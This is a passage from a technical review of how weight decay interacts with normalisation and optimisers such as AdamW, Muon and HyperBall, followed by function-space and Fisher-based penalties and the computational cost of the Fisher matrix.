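van Laarhoven derived the steady norm with a simple model of random gradients. The paper prints the resulting effective learning rate as √(η/λ), but its own formulas give √(ηλ). The experiments agree with the second expression. In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate for SGD was proportional to 1/λ, which keeps ηλ constant. When the weights were reset to length 1 after every step, λ had almost no effect on test error unless it was large.

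### Rotational equilibrium

*Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2023) extended the calculation to other optimisers and to the weights of individual neurons. It models training as a random walk in which noise from small batches dominates the gradient. Random steps are perpendicular to the weights on average, so the analysis also applies approximately to layers without normalisation. The paper calls the steady state rotational equilibrium. The table gives its formulas for scale-invariant weights, with values for some common settings.

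| Optimiser | Turn per step | ηλ | Radians |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | √(2ηλ) | 0.00005 | 0.0100 |
| SGD with momentum α = 0.9 | √(2ηλ/(1 + α)) | 0.00005 | 0.0073 |
| AdamW, β₁ = 0.9 | √(2ηλ(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)) | 0.0001 | 0.0032 |
| Lion, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.99 | √(πηλ[(1 − β₁)² + β₁²(1 − β₂)/(1 + β₂)]) | 0.0001 | 0.0021 |

Momentum makes successive turns point in similar directions, so small turns can add up to a large movement, and the values therefore do not rank speed.

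None of these formulas contains the size of the gradient, so every neuron turns at the same average rate. With Adam and an L2 penalty, the steady turn does depend on the gradient's size, so some neurons turn faster than others. Kosson and colleagues attribute part of AdamW's advantage over Adam with an L2 penalty to this difference. They also built optimisers that set the average turn directly, and found that these gave the benefits of weight decay with much less need for warmup, the gradual increase in learning rate at the start of training.

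The derivation above dropped a term and assumed that the norm was steady at every step. Itin (2026), in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, removes both simplifications. For SGD in any stationary state,

(2ηλ − η²λ²) E[r²] = η² E‖∇L‖²,

where E averages over training steps. This is exact for steps of any size and for any noise with finite averages. Even at ηλ = 0.1, the dropped term changes the average squared norm by only about 5%, for a given average squared gradient.

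Itin's second result explains why η and λ appear as a product. Suppose we multiply the learning rate of the scale-invariant layers by k, divide their λ by k and multiply their starting weights by √k. The network then computes the same function at every step of SGD as it would have without these changes, with or without momentum. The same holds for AdamW if its constant ε is zero and the starting weights are multiplied by k instead of √k. The settings of all other parameters must stay fixed, and clipping gradients by their overall norm breaks the equivalence. In a small network with a trained output layer, changing every learning rate together altered the results by around one per cent.

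Language models satisfy these conditions only approximately, but Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) found results close to the prediction in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*. They trained one model with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.2, and another with η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1. The training losses were nearly the same, and the query and key matrices they examined were about twice as large in the second run.

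### Optimisers with steps of bounded size

The second calculation needs no scale invariance. Consider an optimiser with decoupled decay,

W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηU,

and suppose that ‖U‖ ≤ 1 in some norm. The triangle inequality gives

‖new W‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)‖W‖ + η.

Subtracting 1/λ from both sides gives

‖new W‖ − 1/λ ≤ (1 − ηλ)(‖W‖ − 1/λ).

If ηλ is at most 1, weights that start within 1/λ of the origin stay within that distance. If they start farther away, their distance beyond 1/λ is multiplied by at most 1 − ηλ at each step, and it tends to zero if the learning rates sum to infinity.

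The optimiser determines which norm weight decay constrains. The entries of Lion's updates and the singular values of Muon's are at most 1 in size, which gives the limits that Chen and colleagues derived for these two optimisers. Kovalev and Borodich (2026), in *Non-Euclidean SGD for Structured Optimization*, treat Muon and SignSGD, a sign-based method similar to Lion, as cases of one method that minimises the loss inside a ball, with weight decay enforcing the constraint. They note that the constraint may act as a regulariser and that for Muon it may favour high-rank matrices, whereas an L2 penalty on the factors of a product favours low-rank ones.

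Rewriting the update as a weighted average makes the link to constrained minimisation clearer:

W ← (1 − ηλ)W + ηλ(−U/λ).

For sign-based methods and Muon, the point in the ball that minimises a linear approximation to the loss, built from the averaged gradient, is −U/λ. Each update moves the weights a fraction ηλ of the way to this point, which is the Frank-Wolfe method for constrained problems. Pethick and colleagues write the update as W ← (1 − sλ)W − sγU, where s follows the learning-rate schedule. The ball then has radius γ/λ and the fraction moved is sλ. They conclude that the decay coefficient λ sets the step size and that γ, nominally the step size, affects only the radius of the ball.

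*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) proves that Muon with decoupled weight decay converges to a point satisfying the first-order conditions for minimising the original loss under the limit on singular values. The proof does not cover non-smooth losses or all practical learning rates.

AdamW requires more care because Adam's update can exceed 1, since its average of squared gradients has a longer memory than its average of gradients. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, no entry of the update exceeds

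(1 − β₁)/√((1 − β₂)(1 − β₁²/β₂)),

provided β₁² < β₂. With β₁ = 0.9, this is 7.3 for β₂ = 0.999 and 1.16 for β₂ = 0.95. AdamW therefore always confines the weights to some ball, but not necessarily to the one of radius 1/λ. The limit of 1/λ that *Implicit Bias of AdamW* gives for converged runs requires gradients from the full data set and learning rates that never increase and sum to infinity.

In ordinary training, gradient noise keeps AdamW's weights far from this limit. The random-walk formula of Kosson and colleagues gives a typical steady-state weight of about √(η/(2λ)). For η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, this is 0.07, compared with a limit of 10. The steady state therefore describes these weights much better than the ball does.

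### One λ, several limits

Muon's limit also depends on the shape of the matrix. Most implementations multiply the orthogonalised update by a factor s that depends on the numbers of inputs and outputs, but don't scale the decay term. The update's largest singular value is then s, and the same proof gives a limit of s/λ. One common factor is the larger of 1 and √(outputs/inputs). Another is 0.2 times the square root of the larger dimension, which gives Muon's updates about the same root-mean-square entry as AdamW's, so that both can use the same learning rate.

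With λ = 0.1, the limits are as follows:

| Update | What the limit applies to | 1,024 inputs, 1,024 outputs | 1,024 inputs, 4,096 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | Largest entry | 10 | 10 |
| Muon, no factor | Largest singular value | 10 | 10 |
| Muon, √(outputs/inputs) | Largest singular value | 10 | 20 |
| Muon, 0.2√(larger dimension) | Largest singular value | 64 | 128 |

The first two rows have the same number but describe very different constraints. No entry of a matrix exceeds its largest singular value, so Muon's ball lies inside Lion's. Lion's ball also contains matrices with much larger singular values, such as the 1,024 × 1,024 matrix whose entries all equal 10, which has a singular value of 10,240. *LionMuon* (2026) describes an optimiser that alternates between the two kinds of step, and so between the two balls.

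Copying λ = 0.1 from one optimiser to another therefore changes the constraint, even if the network's parameterisation stays the same. The limits in the table are approximate because Muon's Newton-Schulz iterations do not make every singular value exactly 1.

### Scaling decay with the learning rate

Under AdamW the steady norm is proportional to √(η/λ), so a constant λ makes the weights shrink as the learning rate falls. Wen and colleagues saw this in a model with 1.2 billion parameters, where the norms of the attention matrices rose during warmup and fell afterwards. Muon behaves similarly. In July 2026, Apte reported a run in which the typical weight fell by about 60% from its peak, and tested a rule that prevents this. The rule multiplies the decay by η/η_max, the current learning rate as a fraction of its peak:

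W ← (1 − λη²/η_max)W − ηU.

Defazio had earlier proposed the same rule to stop gradients from growing late in training, but Apte justifies it differently. Suppose the learning rates sum to infinity but their squares have a finite sum, as in the classical theory of SGD. The total effect of ordinary decay is then unlimited and can keep training from reaching a minimum of the loss. The total effect of scaled decay is finite, so with SGD and bounded weights the gradient of the original loss still comes arbitrarily close to zero. With scaled decay, Muon keeps the guarantee it has without decay, which includes an allowance for gradient noise.

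The experiments used mixture-of-experts language models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward blocks. All runs had λ = 0.1 and a learning rate that ended at a tenth of its peak.

| Parameters (millions) | Training tokens (billions) | Best loss, constant decay | Best loss, scaled decay | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72.7 | 18.4 | 3.350 | 3.297 | 21.7% |
| 264.9 | 57.7 | 2.971 | 2.915 | 27.5% |
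| 520.0 | 116.9 | 2.799 | 2.754 | 26.5% |
| 932.4 | 197.1 | 2.675 | 2.630 | 29.4% |

The last column gives the reduction in steps needed to match the best loss under constant decay. The largest model needed 264,000 steps instead of 374,000.

The gain is large and consistent, but escape from Muon's ball probably doesn't explain it. Apte notes that singular values above 1/λ can arise in feed-forward layers, which constant decay would prevent. But these runs used the factor 0.2√(larger dimension), so the limit for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix was 64. At the end of the largest run with constant decay, the typical entry was about 0.029, so a matrix of this shape would have a Frobenius norm of about 30, which its largest singular value cannot exceed.

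A more plausible explanation is that the weights changed direction more slowly with scaled decay. At the end of training, they were about 5.4 times larger than with constant decay, while the learning rate was the same, so each step changed their direction about 5.4 times less. In this respect scaled decay resembles a steeper learning-rate schedule, and part of the gain may come from that. Running constant decay with a lower final learning rate, and tuning λ for each rule, would show how much.

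Evidence from a larger model is limited to weight size. According to Apte, Thinking Machines Lab trained its frontier-scale model Inkling using Muon with weight decay proportional to η², and reported that the overall size of the weights stayed stable across training runs of different lengths.

### Fixing the norm: HyperBall

HyperBall, introduced by Wen and colleagues, replaces decay with a direct constraint. Let N(X) = X/‖X‖ be a matrix scaled to Frobenius norm 1, let R be the norm of the weight matrix at the start of training, and let U be the update from any base optimiser. The rule is

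W ← R·N(W − ηR·N(U)).

The optimiser takes a step of length ηR and rescales the result to norm R, without using a decay coefficient λ. If the step is perpendicular to the weights, it turns them by about η radians, so a learning rate of 0.01 produces the same turn that SGD reached when gradient and decay balanced. Wen and colleagues apply the rule to the attention and feed-forward matrices. They train the embeddings and normalisation gains with ordinary Adam because the size of those parameters can be meaningful. They argue that fixing the norm of a matrix next to a normalisation layer does not restrict the network, since the layer's trainable gain can supply any scale.

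At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with weight decay gave a speed-up of about 10% over AdamW, measured by how many tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss. Muon with HyperBall gave 20–30%. HyperBall's advantage over Muon with weight decay is therefore roughly 9–18%, and it grew with the length of training. HyperBall also made the best learning rate more stable across network depths. Between 4 and 512 layers, the best rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 with HyperBall, about 3 with AdamW and about 4 with Muon with weight decay.

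Other comparisons are less clear. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with Muon and HyperBall had a final loss 0.04 lower than one trained with AdamW, but the two runs differed in base optimiser as well as norm control, and the researchers chose the settings by hand. On a public speed benchmark for small language models, adding HyperBall to Adam reduced the steps needed from 5,625 to 4,875. Muon took 3,325 steps with either tuned weight decay or HyperBall, and the final losses differed by less than 0.001.

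Two later papers examined where HyperBall's advantage comes from. Muon with HyperBall typically has a higher loss than Muon with decay early in training and overtakes it near the end. In *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) trace this mainly to the size of the turns. If c is the cosine of the angle between W and U, a step with decoupled decay turns the weights by an angle φ with

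tan φ = η‖U‖√(1 − c²)/((1 − ηλ)‖W‖ − ηc‖U‖).

HyperBall fixes ‖W‖ and the length of the step, so only η and c can change the turn. After the start of training, c had little effect. Under a constant learning rate, the effective step size of Muon with weight decay fell quickly as its weights grew, while HyperBall's stayed almost constant. Xiao and colleagues calculated the learning rate Muon would need at each step to match HyperBall's effective step size. Using these learning rates reproduced part of HyperBall's slow start and late gain.

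Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTransfer*, prove a stronger result for scale-invariant networks. HyperBall follows the same path as Muon with decay if its learning rate is

η‖U‖/((1 − ηλ)s),

where s is a running calculation of the norm Muon's weights would have, and if each gradient is rescaled to match that norm. In a language model modified to be exactly scale-invariant, this made HyperBall reproduce Muon's loss curve, and the inverse construction made Muon reproduce HyperBall's. Their version for ordinary networks evaluates the gradient at weights rescaled to Muon's norm, so it does not show that the norm is irrelevant there.

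Yuan and colleagues also found that the usual comparisons are flawed, because the same learning-rate schedule can reduce the effective rate by different amounts. When both learning rates fell to a tenth of their peak, HyperBall's effective rate fell to 0.1 of its peak but Muon's fell to 0.047, on average. Muon with HyperBall was still better after they matched these ratios, but Muon with weight decay gained the same advantage when they gave it the learning rates implied by HyperBall's path. The benefit therefore seems to come from the schedule for how far the weights turn at each step, which HyperBall makes easier to set, rather than from the constraint itself.

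### Does pretraining still need the penalty?

HyperBall holds the norm of the constrained matrices constant, so an L2 penalty on them would add only a constant to the loss. Its results show that training can reach a low pretraining loss without favouring smaller weights in those matrices. Wen and colleagues call their work a proof of concept that "it is possible to remove weight decay altogether".

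Some control of weight size is still necessary, or at least useful. Switching decay off in AdamW, with the schedule unchanged, made the weights grow, reduced the angle they turned at each step and raised the final loss. HyperBall also still depends on the choice of coordinates. Its sphere is Euclidean, so stretching some weights more than others changes the constraint, and its radius comes from the initialisation. HyperBall doesn't settle which base optimiser to use either. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) found that optimiser rankings reverse between batch sizes with HyperBall as well as with decay.

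The case for dropping the penalty is strongest for hidden matrices in normalised language models that see each piece of text about once. It is weaker where a model can overfit, or where the size of a layer's weights affects its output and no trainable gain can compensate. The case also relies on comparisons of pretraining loss. In Han and colleagues' long run, the decay with the lowest pretraining loss did not give the best results after fine-tuning, so a method that matches weight decay's pretraining loss could still produce a model that fine-tunes less well. Fine-tuning HyperBall models alongside models trained with several values of λ would test this.

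## Penalties measured on the function

HyperBall reaches a low pretraining loss without preferring small weights. A model that can overfit, or forget an earlier task, may still benefit from a preference among functions, and a penalty can express one directly if it uses the network's outputs instead of its weights. *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance* (2023) treats the distance between two networks as a property of their outputs over a chosen distribution of inputs. A penalty of this kind has the form

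E_x[ρ(f(x; θ), f(x; θ₀))],

where ρ is a distance between outputs and θ₀ holds the weights of a reference network. The weights enter only through the outputs. The penalty therefore has the same value in every coordinate system, linear or not, and at every setting of a redundant parameterisation that gives the same function.

### Comparing outputs with a reference

Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, measure the difference between two networks f and g by the expected squared Euclidean distance between their outputs, E_x‖f(x) − g(x)‖². This can be estimated by averaging over a sample of inputs, which need no labels. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a few hundred images were usually enough to estimate the distance to within a few per cent.

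They also found that the distance between two networks' weights does not reliably indicate the distance between their functions. Three networks with different random starting weights began at almost the same function, although their weights were far apart. For most of training, the weight distance between successive epochs was negatively correlated with the function distance.

The penalty pulls the function towards the reference, as weight decay pulls the weights towards zero. If the reference is the zero function, the penalty is the mean squared output. Decoupled decay also penalises this quantity in a bias-free ReLU network with exact Gauss-Newton blocks. For a model that predicts probabilities, the penalty is usually a KL divergence, λE_x KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref). For the coin that landed heads 9 times in 10, with a fair coin as the reference and λ = 0.1, the estimate is p = 0.879 whether the parameter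 is the log-odds, the probability of heads or the probability of tails. The L2 penalty gave 0.776, 0.891 and 0.901 respectively.

The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. For coins with p = 0.9 and p = 0.99, it is 0.144 in one order and 0.071 in the other.

Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization*, note that a KL penalty to a frozen reference model is established practice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. They tested a related penalty in self-distillation, where a model learns to match the predictions it makes when it can also read a worked solution. Their penalty is the square of the Fisher-Rao distance,

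d(p, q) = 2 arccos(Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)),

which is the length of the shortest path between two distributions under the Fisher metric. The reference is a copy of the model that they refresh every 64 steps. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks that differ from the training problems. The model scored 51.9 before this training.

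| Optimiser | No penalty | Squared weight distance | Squared Fisher-Rao distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 52.4 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| K-FAC | 53.8 | 57.2 | 60.5 |

The output penalty also beat the weight penalty with two other training losses, by 0.9 to 2.3 points. Each figure is a mean of three runs, and the comparison is fair only if the strength of each penalty was well chosen. The choice of reference had a larger effect than the choice of distance. Keeping the reference fixed at the starting model lowered the best score from 60.5 to 55.6 and accuracy on problems like those in training from 82.7 to 71.8.

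### The Fisher-Rao norm

A penalty can also use the Fisher matrix without a separate reference network. Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2017), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, define the squared Fisher-Rao norm of a network as

θᵀF(θ)θ.

The norm has a "model" version, in which F averages over labels from the network, and an "empirical" version, in which F averages over labels from the data.

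The formula looks like the squared length of a small change, dᵀFd, which is the same in any coordinates. But θ is a position, so a reparameterisation ψ = φ(θ) with Jacobian J turns it into φ(θ), not Jθ. The norm in the new coordinates is

φ(θ)ᵀJ⁻ᵀFJ⁻¹φ(θ).

If φ is linear, then φ(θ) = Jθ and the factors of J cancel. They generally don't cancel if φ is nonlinear or shifts the origin. At p = 0.9, the coin's squared norm is 0.43 in log-odds, 9 in the probability of heads and 0.11 in the probability of tails. Liang and colleagues claim exact invariance only for linear maps, and "infinitesimal invariance" for nonlinear ones.

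Rescaling a ReLU unit does not change the Fisher norm, whose square is θᵀFθ. Doubling the unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones multiplies θ by a diagonal matrix S and leaves the function unchanged. The Fisher matrix becomes S⁻¹FS⁻¹, so the factors of S cancel in the norm. For f(x) = abx, with inputs of mean square 1 and squared-error noise of variance 1, the squared norm is 4a²b². It is 144 at both (a, b) = (2, 3) and (a, b) = (1, 6), although the squared Euclidean lengths are 13 and 37.

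Liang and colleagues prove a stronger result for ReLU networks without biases. Let D(x) hold the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. In a network with m weight matrices, D(x)θ = mf(x), and therefore

θᵀFθ = m²E[(g·f)²],

where g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. Any two settings of the same architecture that compute the same function thus have the same norm. The factor m² still depends on how the function is written: a single weight w = 6 has a squared norm of 36, a quarter of the value for the product ab = 6. Dividing by m² removes the difference.

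When the network has biases, the rescaling result still holds but the stronger one does not. The functions ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(x) + 1 agree on all positive inputs. Both have the form a·ReLU(bx + c) + d, but on these inputs D(x)θ is 2x + 2 for the first and 2x + 1 for the second, so their norms differ.

Liang and colleagues proposed the norm as a measure of a trained network's complexity. On CIFAR-10, the empirical norm was 22.7 after training on the true labels and 36.0 after training on random ones, a ratio of 0.63. The ratio for the spectral norm, a product of the layers' largest singular values, was 0.66, so both norms separated the two cases about equally well.

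### Elastic weight consolidation

A network that learns task B after task A tends to forget A. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, discourages changes to the weights that mattered for A. Garg, Kolhe and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, give its penalty as

(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

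where θ* holds the weights after task A and Fᵢ is the diagonal Fisher entry for weight i. The method stores two numbers per weight and no examples from task A.

Keeping only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix F can give a very poor estimate of how much a parameter change alters the function. For f(x) = abx at (a, b) = (2, 3), F is [[9, 6], [6, 4]]. Moving (a, b) by d = 0.01 × (2, −3) leaves the product ab unchanged to first order, and the full quadratic form, dᵀFd, is 0. Moving by d = 0.01 × (2, 3) raises ab by about 0.12, and the full form is 0.0144. The diagonal form is 0.0072 for both moves.

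Even with the full matrix, the penalty ½dᵀFd is accurate only near θ*, because it matches the KL divergence from the old predictions only to second order. Farther away, the higher-order terms can dominate, and the penalty again depends on the coordinates. The next table starts from a coin with p = 0.9.

| New p | KL from the old coin | ½Fd² in log-odds | ½Fd² in p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.00052 | 0.00051 | 0.00056 |
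| 0.99 | 0.144 | 0.259 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.217 | 0.889 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 0.87 | 3.56 |

The three measures nearly agree for the smallest move but differ by factors of two or more for larger ones. The quadratic form in log-odds puts p = 0.99 farther from the old coin than p = 0.5, which is the opposite of their order under KL.

Benjamin and colleagues avoided the expansion by storing examples. They trained a network on eight versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels in a different random order. They stored 1,024 past images and the network's earlier outputs on them, and used these to compute a function-space penalty. The penalty preserved accuracy on the first task better than EWC or retraining on the same images, but not as well as Synaptic Intelligence, which, like EWC, penalises weight changes. The memory also took less space than EWC's stored numbers, which took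 as much as 1,465 images.

The penalties compare as follows, assuming fixed inputs and no damping. "Affine" means linear plus a shift.

| Penalty | Keeps its value under | Needs | Ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function-space distance or KL to a reference | Any change of coordinates | Inputs and the reference's outputs on them | Outputs on other inputs |
| Fisher-Rao norm | Invertible linear maps | Inputs, and labels from the model or the data | Outputs on other inputs |
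| Full Fisher quadratic form | Invertible affine maps | Old weights and a matrix too large to store | Changes in F away from the old weights |
| EWC | Shifting and rescaling each parameter | Old weights and one number for each | The same, and interactions between weights |
| K-FAC quadratic form | Invertible affine maps of a layer's inputs and outputs | Old weights and two small matrices per layer | Changes in F, and interactions between layers |

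### Combining fine-tuned models

*Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) uses the K-FAC form in a setting where the quadratic approximation is exact. Task arithmetic fine-tunes one pretrained model separately on several tasks and adds up the resulting weight changes. The combined model often performs worse than the separate models because the weight change for one task alters the outputs on another task's inputs.

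They first replace the network with its linear approximation around the pretrained weights. Adding a weight change τ then moves the outputs by exactly D(x)τ, and the mean squared movement on another task's inputs is

E_x‖D(x)τ‖² = τᵀGτ, with G = E_x[DᵀD].

G is the Gauss-Newton matrix for squared error, so K-FAC can approximate it with matrices A and B for each layer. The owner of one task's data can compute A and B once and share them without sharing the data. If T is the change in a layer's weight matrix, that layer contributes tr(TᵀBTA) to the penalty.

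To keep computational requirements constant as tasks accumulate, Porrello and colleagues merge the matrices by summing the Bs and averaging the As. This discards any link between A and B across tasks, just as K-FAC does across examples.

They tested the method on eight image-classification tasks with three versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The table gives the average accuracy after simply adding the weight changes.

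| Penalty during fine-tuning | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Diagonal Gauss-Newton | 80.1 | 82.9 | 87.9 |
| K-FAC, merged | 85.8 | 88.3 | 91.6 |
| Output changes on the other tasks' images | 85.0 | 88.2 | 90.9 |
| Separate models, not combined | 90.9 | 92.4 | 93.8 |

The K-FAC runs used a higher learning rate than earlier work, but that does not explain the gain. With the same settings and no penalty, the two smaller models averaged only 75.2 and 79.0.

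The approximation reduced accuracy only slightly on these tasks. Keeping separate matrices for each task raised the ViT-B/32 result from 85.8 to 86.5 and did not help ViT-B/16. The loss was larger on some other tests. On six language tasks with the model T5-base, the K-FAC penalty scored 78.7, compared with 81.3 for the penalty that used the other tasks' data and 76.9 for no penalty. On two harder tests, each of which split the classes of one satellite or aerial image collection into separate tasks, K-FAC scored 4.7 and 6.5 points lower than the data-based penalty. It scored 1.4 points higher on a similar test with ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic and other unusual renderings of objects.

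Peak training memory rose by about 12%, from 11.5 to 12.9 gigabytes, while the data-based penalty raised it to 12.3 gigabytes. The matrices for ViT-B/16 took about 550 megabytes. Keeping only eight blocks along the diagonal of each matrix cut this to about 70 megabytes but lowered accuracy from 88.3% to 87.1%.

### The choice of inputs

Like the volume correction for priors, these penalties give the same result in all coordinates only after the choice of what to measure is fixed. For a function penalty, that choice includes the inputs at which the function is evaluated, and it can change the result as much as a change of coordinates does.

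The regression with one weak direction shows how much a function penalty depends on the inputs used to measure it. Its two inputs have mean squares of 1 and 0.01, so the mean squared output is θ₁² + 0.01θ₂². Penalising half of this with λ = 0.1 shrinks both weights to 0.909, as decoupled decay did with the natural gradient. If the penalty is instead measured on separate, uncorrelated inputs that both have mean square 1, the mean squared output becomes θ₁² + θ₂², and the second weight falls to 0.091, as it did under the L2 penalty. In a linear model, an L2 penalty is therefore a function penalty for inputs that vary equally in every direction. Specifying the inputs makes this assumption explicit and preserves it when the coordinates change.

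A more serious objection is that penalising a network's outputs on the training inputs may not prevent overfitting. In regression, two networks that fit every training example exactly have the same outputs on those inputs, so the penalty can't distinguish them. For example, the functions x and x³ agree at −1, 0 and 1 but differ by 6 at x = 2. An ordinary L2 penalty can still favour one such solution over another, which was its purpose in Krogh and Hertz's analysis.

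Unlabelled inputs can help, because the penalty doesn't require the right answers. At x = 2, the squared output is 4 for the function x and 64 for x³, so adding this input to the sample makes a penalty on the mean squared output favour x. The sample has to cover the range of inputs on which the model will be used. A few hundred inputs were enough to measure the distance between two networks, but they may not be enough for training, which can keep the outputs small at a fixed set of points and let them grow in between. Drawing fresh inputs at each step reduces this risk. A metric that also compares derivatives, like the one Bai and colleagues proposed, would constrain the function around each input as well.

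Porrello and colleagues tested how well generic inputs can replace those from each task. They computed one set of K-FAC matrices on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and used it for all eight tasks. Accuracy was 84.7 on ViT-B/32 and 86.0 on ViT-B/16, which is 1.1 and 2.3 points lower than with task-specific matrices but still far higher than with no penalty. The tasks were all image classification, so the result supports substituting related inputs but not arbitrary ones.

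A large network usually still has weight changes with zero length under the Gauss-Newton matrix, however many inputs are added. Roy and colleagues show that in a Laplace approximation built on this matrix, all the probability spread along such directions comes from the prior, because the data provide no information about them. If a direction leaves the function unchanged on every possible input, leaving it unpenalised does not harm predictions, though the weights may drift and disrupt later training, as in Kim's experiment with unbalanced matrices. If it changes the function only on inputs outside the sample, it needs another constraint, which can be a small L2 penalty or some weight decay. Porrello and colleagues kept AdamW's decay at 0.1 in their image experiments. In those directions, the programmer's choice of coordinates again determines which function training produces.

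## What the Fisher metric costs to compute

Porrello and colleagues had to compute their K-FAC matrices only once for each task, whereas an optimiser has to keep its matrices up to date throughout training, often for a much larger model.

The full Fisher matrix of a network with P parameters has P² entries. For a billion parameters, that is 10¹⁸ entries, or 4 exabytes in 32-bit numbers. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of operations needed to compute the matrix from N examples and invert it as on the order of NP² + P³. The P³ term alone is 10²⁷ operations, so one training step would take a machine running at 10¹⁸ operations a second about 30 years.

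### Wide layers and large vocabularies

For a layer with m inputs and n outputs, K-FAC's input and output factors together have m² + n² entries, while the layer has mn weights. The ratio of entries to weights is m/n + n/m, which is 2 for a square layer and grows as the layer becomes more lopsided. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million weights, and its factors have 285 million entries. Inverting the factors takes on the order of m³ + n³ operations, so the output factor of this layer takes about 64 times as many operations to invert as the input factor.

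Building the factors also takes a lot of computation. Each token adds one outer product to each factor, which takes about 2(m² + n²) operations in total, or 570 million for this layer. The ordinary forward and backward passes take about 6mn operations per token, or 403 million, so computing the factors from every token takes more operations than computing the layer's gradient.

*Scalable Thermodynamic Second-order Optimization* (Donatella, Duffield and colleagues, 2025) gives the time as O(bRn² + n³) and the memory as O(bRn + n²) for a layer with n inputs and n outputs, trained on b sequences of R tokens. Building the matrices takes most of the time when the batch has many more tokens than the layer has units, and inverting them matters most for wide layers and small batches. Operation counts understate how long inversion takes, because GPUs run it less efficiently than matrix multiplication.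 Donatella and colleagues work for a company that designs analogue hardware to do the inversions.

The output layer is the one very lopsided layer in a language model, because it produces a score for every entry in the vocabulary. In GPT-2, it has 768 inputs and about 50,000 outputs. Its output factor would have 2.5 billion entries and take 10 gigabytes, although the layer has only 39 million weights. With a vocabulary of 152,000, as in the Qwen3 models, the same factor would take 92 gigabytes. Researchers usually leave this layer out. Dangel, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025) did so in *Position* when they timed K-FAC on a small language model, and Jukić and Titov apply K-FAC only to the attention and feed-forward matrices.

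### Solving for the step without the matrix

The natural gradient d solves Fd = ∇L, and an iterative solver such as the conjugate gradient method can approximate d using only products of F with a vector. The Gauss-Newton form of the matrix allows such a product without storing F:

Fv = (1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢᵀ(Hᵢ(Dᵢv)).

The first step, working from the right, computes Dᵢv, the change in the outputs for a small parameter change along v. Multiplying this by the small matrix Hᵢ gives a slope for each output, and ordinary backpropagation carries those slopes back to the parameters. The solver stores only a few vectors of length P, and its running time is the number of iterations multiplied by the time for each matrix-vector product.

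Dangel and colleagues timed matrix-vector products on one A40 GPU, using the image classifier ResNet-50 (26 million parameters) and a language model with 124 million. A product with the Hessian took 4.5 to 5.5 times as long as a gradient computation and used 3 to 4.5 times the memory. Products with the Gauss-Newton and Fisher matrices were generally faster and used less memory. If each product took as long as four gradient computations, a solve with 50 iterations would take as long as 200.

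Stopping early saves time but gives a less accurate solution. The number of iterations needed grows roughly as the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues. If these are 1 and 10⁻⁶, damping of 0.001 lowers the ratio from a million to about a thousand and cuts the iterations by a factor of about 30. Damping makes the solve faster and more stable but reduces invariance. Every product must also use the same F, so the batch can't be changed or dropout (randomly switching off units) applied partway through.

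Bao and colleagues tried iterative solvers for influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affected a model's output and require the same kind of inverse. On language models, neither conjugate gradients nor a related method, LiSSA, produced usable estimates in a practical amount of time, so they used EK-FAC instead. Their result is only indirect evidence about training, where a rough solution may be good enough.

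### Inverting in the space of examples

A batch usually has far fewer examples than the network has parameters. Take a network with one output and squared error, and let M be the matrix whose B rows hold the derivatives of the output on each example. Up to scale, the Gauss-Newton matrix is MᵀM and the gradient is Mᵀr, where r lists the errors. The damped step is then

(MᵀM + δI)⁻¹Mᵀr = Mᵀ(MMᵀ + δI)⁻¹r.

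The two sides of the identity are equal because (MᵀM + δI)Mᵀ = Mᵀ(MMᵀ + δI). The identity's left side requires inverting a P × P matrix, and its right side a B × B matrix, which takes about B²P operations to form and B³ to invert.

For the product f(x) = abx at a = 2 and b = 3, with one example at x = 1, M is the row (3, 2). The matrix MᵀM is 2 × 2 and singular, but MMᵀ is the number 13. With a target of 5 and η = 0.1, the undamped step is −0.1 × (3, 2)/13, or −0.023 in a and −0.015 in b. This is the pseudoinverse step calculated earlier for the same product.

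Example-space inversion avoids storing F, but storing M can also take a lot of memory. With 1,000 examples and a billion parameters, MMᵀ has a million entries, but M has 10¹² and takes 4 terabytes. If the network has c outputs, M needs Bc rows, and c is very large for a language model, which has an output for every vocabulary entry at every position. The step also uses curvature from the current batch alone, whereas K-FAC can average its factors over many batches.

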